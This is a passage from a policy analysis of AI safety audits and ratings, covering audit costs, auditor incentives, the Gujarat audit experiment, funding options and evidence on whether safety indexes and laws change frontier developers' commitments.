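A public agency is also a better recipient for this money than a private auditor. An agency could in theory order unnecessary reinspections to raise revenue, but a salaried inspector gains little from doing so. An auditing firm that earned a second fee after every adverse finding would have a much more direct conflict of interest.

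### A hypothetical: what an audit could cost two developers

The expected cost of an audit, including the chance of failing it, is

F + p × (R + M + d × L)

where F is the audit fee, p is the chance of an adverse finding, R is the repeat fee, M is the cost of repairs, d is the number of days of delay and L is the revenue lost per day.

Both companies in this example are hypothetical. The fees are loosely based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for a Level 2 audit, and the other figures are invented. The small developer is small only by frontier standards, since its revenue is just above the Illinois threshold for an audit.

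| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $36.5 billion | $548 million |
| Revenue per day | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Audit fee (F) | $2 million | $1 million |
| Chance of an adverse finding (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Repeat fee (R) | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Repairs (M) | $5 million | $2 million |
| Delay to a new model (d) | 30 days | 30 days |
| Revenue lost per day of delay (L) | $5 million | $75,000 |

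The last row assumes that the new model would have increased each company's revenue by 5%. Multiplying the costs of failure by the 20% chance of an adverse finding gives these expected costs:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $2 million (6%) | $1 million (51%) |
| Repeat audit | $200,000 (1%) | $100,000 (5%) |
| Repairs | $1 million (3%) | $400,000 (21%) |
| Delay | $30 million (90%) | $450,000 (23%) |
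| Total | $33.2 million | $1.95 million |

Delay is the main cost for the large developer, whose expected cost of delay exceeds the audit fee once the delay is longer than two days. The small developer's main cost is the audit fee, because the expected cost of delay exceeds it only after about 67 days. The small developer's total cost is much lower in dollars but is about 0.36% of its yearly revenue, four times the large developer's share.

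The result for the large developer is fairly robust. Lost revenue overstates the damage, because the company avoids some costs and may make many of the sales later. But even if it permanently lost only a fifth of the delayed revenue, delay would still account for 65% of its expected cost.

The small developer's result depends more on the assumptions. If the developer relied on one new model to raise its revenue by 50% instead of 5%, delay would account for 75% of its expected cost. An audit could then be more dangerous to a small company than to a large one, because a single late release could leave the small company short of cash.

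Illinois's law doesn't require any delay after an adverse finding. If neither company held back its model, the expected totals would fall to $3.2 million and $1.5 million, and the audit fee would make up roughly two thirds of each. The large costs would arise only if the developer's board, a regulator or an important customer insisted on repairs before release.

The formula also leaves out fines and lost customers. The maximum fine for a first violation would add at most $200,000 to either expected total. Losing customers worth 1% of a year's revenue would add $73 million for the large developer and $1.1 million for the small one, more than any other item in the table. There is little basis for guessing how many customers would leave, so this could be the largest cost or close to zero.

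### The case against paying your own auditor

Given these numbers, a large developer might look for a lenient auditor. Suppose one auditor would report an adverse finding 20% of the time and another only 5%. If adverse findings led to the 30-day delay above, choosing the lenient auditor would save the large developer an expected $23.4 million a year, almost twelve times the audit fee. The small developer would save about $710,000.

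The auditor has a reason to be lenient too. Illinois's rule stops a developer from paying less for a bad report, but the developer can hire a different auditor next year. An auditor that hopes to keep a $2 million contract for another five years has $10 million at stake. This can influence how the auditor judges a borderline case, even if nobody discusses it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence on credit ratings, from a comparison of an agency paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

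Outside assessors have mostly relied on AI developers' goodwill for access to future models, so even an unpaid assessor could hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. In Illinois, auditors' legal right to materials should help during an audit, but it doesn't entitle them to be hired again.

There are still good arguments for having developers pay for their own audits. The company that creates the risk, rather than the taxpayer, pays to have it checked. The developer can start quickly and choose an auditor who understands its systems, which matters when so few people do. A company that wants to find its own weaknesses may also choose a tough auditor, but the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to do that.

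### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

On paper, the auditors faced stricter controls than SB 315 will impose in Illinois. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed inaccurate reports. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row.

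The audits were still unreliable. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants in the ordinary system that reported paying anything paid 24,000 on average. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

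1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

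Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The figure was 23 percentage points lower under the new system, which is the 80% reduction.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused much of the false reporting, and that removing a few dishonest firms wouldn't have solved it.

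About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate reports might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

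The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also give good reasons to think the changes depended on one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no repeat checks, and without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

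Some of this would work well for AI audits. A second team could repeat a sample of the first auditor's checks on test dates and results. It would be harder to check whether the first auditor was right to call a late test a minor departure, because two honest auditors could disagree. Paying a bonus for agreement on such questions might only encourage auditors to guess what the second team would think.

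Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has only a few specialist groups, each with its own expertise. A random draw could assign a biology specialist to check computer security. The draw would have to be for a lead auditor, who could then bring in other experts.

The new system paid auditors almost twice the ordinary price. Doubling the fee would add only $2 million to the hypothetical large developer's expected cost of $33.2 million, but it would raise the small developer's total by about half.

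### Other ways to pay the auditor

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers, funds run by regulators, industry-wide levies and payment by business customers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Most of these could be combined with assigning auditors, as in Gujarat.

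With a pooled fund, no developer can threaten to take its money elsewhere. It also needn't cost much. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise $6.8 million a year, enough for about six audits at $1 million each. The risk is that whoever runs the fund becomes the auditors' new client. If an industry association ran it, the developers together could favour lenient auditors, just as a single developer can now. A regulator would be a better choice, though developers could still lobby it to keep the budget small.

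Assigning auditors directly addresses the problem of developers choosing their own. The evidence from Gujarat is unusually good, although assignment was tested there as part of a package of reforms. In AI, the main weakness of this approach is the shortage of auditors. A developer also couldn't turn down an assigned auditor it considered incompetent or bad at protecting secrets, so it would need a way to object, with someone else deciding whether the objection was reasonable.

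A publicly funded auditor wouldn't depend on developers for money. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which shows that a government can build serious expertise. But the equivalent US centre has far fewer resources, and a new government can cut either budget. Governments may also want their own country's AI companies to do well. It is also hard to justify making taxpayers pay to check companies that earn billions of dollars a quarter, unless the state recovers the money from those companies through a charge like New York's.

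Insurers have the clearest financial interest in an accurate audit, because they pay claims when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention for this reason. (Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit from more demand for AI insurance.) But if a policy covers $100 million and an attack causes $1 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $900 million. Insurers have also raised the possibility of excluding AI risks altogether, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

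Business customers could pay for audits because they rely on the models, especially in fields such as health care. A hospital group might ask better questions about medical errors than a general auditor would. But each customer would prefer that another customer pay, since everyone could use the published result. Customers also have less reason to pay for checks on biological weapons or developers' internal use of models, where most of the harm would fall on other people.

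A fund run by a regulator, with assigned auditors and repeat checks, looks like the best of these options for catastrophic risk. Insurers and customers could pay for additional audits of the risks they care about. Illinois would probably have to amend SB 315 to adopt the whole system, because the law requires the developer to hire the auditor.

Developers could try part of it sooner. SB 315 doesn't specify how a developer must choose among qualified auditors, so several developers could let an independent body assign auditors from an approved list at a fixed price. Each developer would still sign its own contract and pay the fee. They could also pay a second team to recheck a random sample of the auditors' work. The arrangement would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could leave before its next audit.

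## Whether ratings and penalties change developers' behaviour

There is little evidence so far that ratings have made AI developers safer. Since the first AI Safety Index in 2024, companies have answered more of the raters' questions, which takes little effort, but four of the leading developers have weakened their promises to pause development, which would be expensive to keep. There is almost no evidence about penalties, because no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under the new laws. However, the deadlines in those laws seem to have changed what companies publish.

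### What would count as an effect

A rating has changed a company's behaviour if the company then acts on a scored item in a way it otherwise would not have. Suppose a rater marks a company down in December for having no whistleblower policy, and the company publishes one in March. The rating may have prompted the policy, but if a new law required one from January, the company might have published it anyway.

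To test whether a rating caused a company to improve, researchers usually compare the company with a similar one that nobody rated. This is hard in AI because there are only about a dozen frontier developers and the raters cover nearly all of them. A rater could create its own comparison by choosing new indicators, announcing a random half of them a year early, and checking whether companies improved more on that half. No AI rater appears to have tried this.

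### Survey answers, ranks and frameworks

The best evidence for an effect on developers' behaviour is participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey of companies. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced in December 2025 that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". This could mean that all five were new participants or only that five was a record. The Institute's Index gives companies credit for answering, and no law requires them to fill in a nonprofit's questionnaire, so the Index probably caused some of this participation. The change is small, because a company can answer every question without making its models safer.

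Participation hasn't grown since. In July 2026 five companies answered again, this time out of nine instead of eight. Meta had been the only American company to refuse in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*. It answered in 2026, while xAI stopped. The same two companies had the most notable changes in rank:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
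|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, C+ | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 2nd, C+ | 2nd, C |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, C | 3rd, C |
| xAI | 4th, D | 7th, F |
| Z.ai | 5th, D | 5th, D- |
| Meta | 6th, D | 4th, D+ |
| DeepSeek | 7th, D | 8th, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8th, D- | 6th, D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 9th, F |

Meta would have risen from sixth to fourth even with its old D, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that, so the rise doesn't show that Meta responded to a bad grade. Meta did make changes, at least on paper. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. Answering the survey may also have helped its grade.

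Of the eight companies graded both times, one got a better grade, four got a worse one and three stayed the same. This doesn't suggest that ratings strongly affect behaviour. But the four lower grades don't prove that those companies became less safe, because the indicators and the panel had changed slightly. Google DeepMind has had the longest time to respond to a drop in rank. It fell behind OpenAI in July 2025, as *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced, and has stayed behind in both editions since.

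The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Outsiders can't check this, and Tegmark has an interest in saying so. He also told Tech Brew that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. This example is more useful because the Index scores that openness, but California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers a few months earlier, so the Index may not have been the reason.

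The same problem is worse for safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, as the Future of Life Institute itself notes. California's SB 53 took effect a month after the December 2025 edition.

Two details suggest that the law mattered more than the grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were also graded in both editions, but they work under different rules in China, and none had published a framework by the second edition. xAI published a fuller framework while doing worse in the Index overall. This is only a rough comparison. Chinese companies may care less about an American nonprofit's opinion, and Mistral had no public framework despite being subject to EU law.

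### How the pledges to pause changed

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's change is the best documented. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

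Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this with a list of safeguards for the whole industry and the statement that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

- It has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.
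- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are worse.

Anthropic's old pledge included a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards that it could relax if others fell short, but it now commits to weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs. It kept the safeguards it already had in place.

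Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for later thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company gave in to this pressure.

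In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the earlier pledge. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to keep a pledge it wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge but not what Anthropic added, such as a public report on its models' risks every three to six months.

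The honesty argument is a good one, but it also gives reason to doubt that public scrutiny can hold a company to a burdensome promise. Anthropic had been graded since 2024 and changed the promise anyway. Its overall grade stayed at C+, and it still ranked first because its closest rivals had weakened their pledges too.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without the pledge, moving the early training of its next model from November to January and pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it to.

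A rating probably didn't cause this delay. Chief executive Dario Amodei described it as proactive, and there were more obvious sources of pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters. The six-week delay is also much shorter than the pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, which could have lasted years.

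### Revisions that lowered a score

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new wording and found several changes that lowered the companies' scores:

| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The argument that a model is safe | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
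| Google DeepMind | Danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have it done | No commitment |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |

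Google DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. A dangerous model adds little risk by that measure if a rival has already released something similar, so the company would have less reason to pause. If every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

Stelling and colleagues say that neither company clearly explained the changes, and contrast this with Anthropic's long public explanation. They also caution that a company can simplify its documents while improving what it does internally. Google DeepMind's updates were mixed, since it also added sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. The lower scores haven't obviously led it to restore its earlier promises, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising it to reverse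 its "backsliding on pause commitments".

### Why a law can reward weaker promises

State laws that punish a large developer for breaking its own framework give it a reason to promise less, if only to avoid the bad publicity. A developer that writes that it "may" rather than "will" test models before internal use can skip the tests without breaking its framework.

There isn't good evidence that these laws have led companies to weaken their promises. Google DeepMind and xAI made the revisions above before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic blamed competition rather than fines. Anthropic has also moved its legal duties into a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. This could reduce the problem, since a company can be ambitious in its voluntary policy and cautious in its legal one. But raters who score only the voluntary policy may give credit for promises that the state can't enforce,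 so they should record which document each promise comes from.

A rating can create the same bad incentive if it measures only whether companies keep their promises. Suppose a rater thinks every developer should run ten particular safety tests before a release. Company A promises all ten and completes eight. Company B promises three and completes all three.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
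| Strength of promise | 10 of 10 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Promise kept | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Broken promises | 2 | 0 |
| Strength × fulfilment | 80% | 30% |

Company A's customers get five more tests than Company B's, but Company B looks better if the rater publishes only the second row, and a state that punishes broken promises could fine only Company A. Publishing the first two rows separately makes the difference clear. If the rater needs a single score, it can multiply the two rows to get the share of the ten tests that each company both promised and completed.

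Suppose Company A cuts its promise from ten tests to the eight it completes. Its fulfilment score rises from 80% to 100%, but its multiplied score stays at 80%, so promising less doesn't improve its overall ranking. The rater should still list the two dropped promises and the reasons for dropping them, which California's law requires large developers to publish.

The rater also needs somewhere to record useful things a company did without promising them, such as Anthropic's delay in November. These deserve credit but should be relied on less than promises, since the company can stop at any time. Non-binding goals fall between promises and these voluntary actions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of its public goals, a better internal method for finding jailbreaks, about three months early.

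The hard part is filling in the second row, which will usually take an auditor.

### Restaurants, workplaces and nursing homes

Ratings and publicity have changed behaviour in some other industries, and researchers there had enough companies to measure it.

The best-known study is *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* by Jin and Leslie (2003). In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display at the entrance. Some cities made display compulsory and others didn't, so Jin and Leslie could compare them. Inspection scores rose, and customers responded to the grades. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

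That last result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a major salmonella outbreak had increased illness in Southern California just before the grades began. Hospital admissions then fell by a similar amount in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may have improved inspection scores without making diners noticeably healthier. Similarly, a rise in AI developers' ratings might not mean that their systems are safer.

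From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, generally issued a press release when it fined a workplace more than about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared cases just above that line with cases just below it, where the violations and fines were almost the same but there was usually no press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Employers seemed to worry mainly about how their workers would react.

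OSHA's publicity had an effect beyond the fine, which is encouraging for the US state AI laws, whose fines are small. But OSHA was publicising specific violations that its own inspectors had found, which is quite different from giving a developer a C+ based on published documents.

US nursing homes show what can go wrong when a rating relies on self-reported data. Since 2008, the government has given each home one to five stars, based partly on inspections and partly on figures the homes report themselves. The stars affect homes' business. *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (Werner, Konetzka and Polsky, 2016) found that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

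Homes therefore had a reason to make their figures look good. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, used hospital bills to identify about 151,000 serious falls among residents and found that homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some of the unreported falls may reflect bad record-keeping rather than dishonesty, but the ratings were too favourable either way.

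Nursing homes' staffing figures had a similar problem. In 2018 the government began calculating staffing from payroll records instead of the homes' own reports. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, by 12% on average. This strengthens the case for relying on automatic test logs instead of an AI developer's own summaries.

### Which conditions hold for AI

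| What helped elsewhere | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors collect the evidence (restaurants, workplaces) | Mostly not; outside tests cover only part of what ratings score |
| Customers see the grade when they choose (restaurants) | No |
| Customers suffer if quality is poor (restaurants, nursing homes) | For everyday errors, but much less for catastrophic risks |
| Companies fear their workers' reaction (workplaces) | Probably yes |
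| A bad result for one company warns many others (workplaces) | Partly; there are few companies, but they watch each other closely |

Ratings probably have the best chance of changing developers' behaviour through workers. Frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few had done so, the other companies became much more interested in those practices "almost without fail". This fits Johnson's findings, but Amodei gives no figures and heads a company that benefits from the story. The recruits were also responding to Anthropic's practices, not to a rating.

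Some evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that the prospect of public embarrassment can change a developer's behaviour. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that the old policy led the company to build much stronger protection against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons than it otherwise would have. Colleagues considering a change to those protections would point out that they'd have to explain it in the next public report. But the policy worked much less well for later safeguards that nobody knew how to build, and Anthropic eventually changed the promise. Ratings may likewise work best on things that a company can achieve without too much sacrifice.

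### Buyers, insurers and investors

There appears to be no public evidence that a buyer, insurer or investor has acted on an AI safety rating. Good evidence would include a large customer requiring a minimum grade, an insurer charging less for a better one, or a fund selling its shares in a developer after a bad one. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors and business customers could use ratings to judge their exposure to risk, but give no example of anyone doing so. Some may use ratings privately, since companies rarely publish how they choose suppliers or set premiums.

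Without such evidence, it is hard to argue that a low grade costs a developer money. Mistral defended itself to Axios after coming last, which suggests some concern for its reputation but doesn't show that it lost any customers.

Investors don't always punish caution. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay in November. But investors were reacting to the company's own announcement rather than a rating, and one morning's trading in a stock that had been public for eleven days is weak evidence of what they want. Some may have been reassured about safety, while others may have bought for unrelated reasons.
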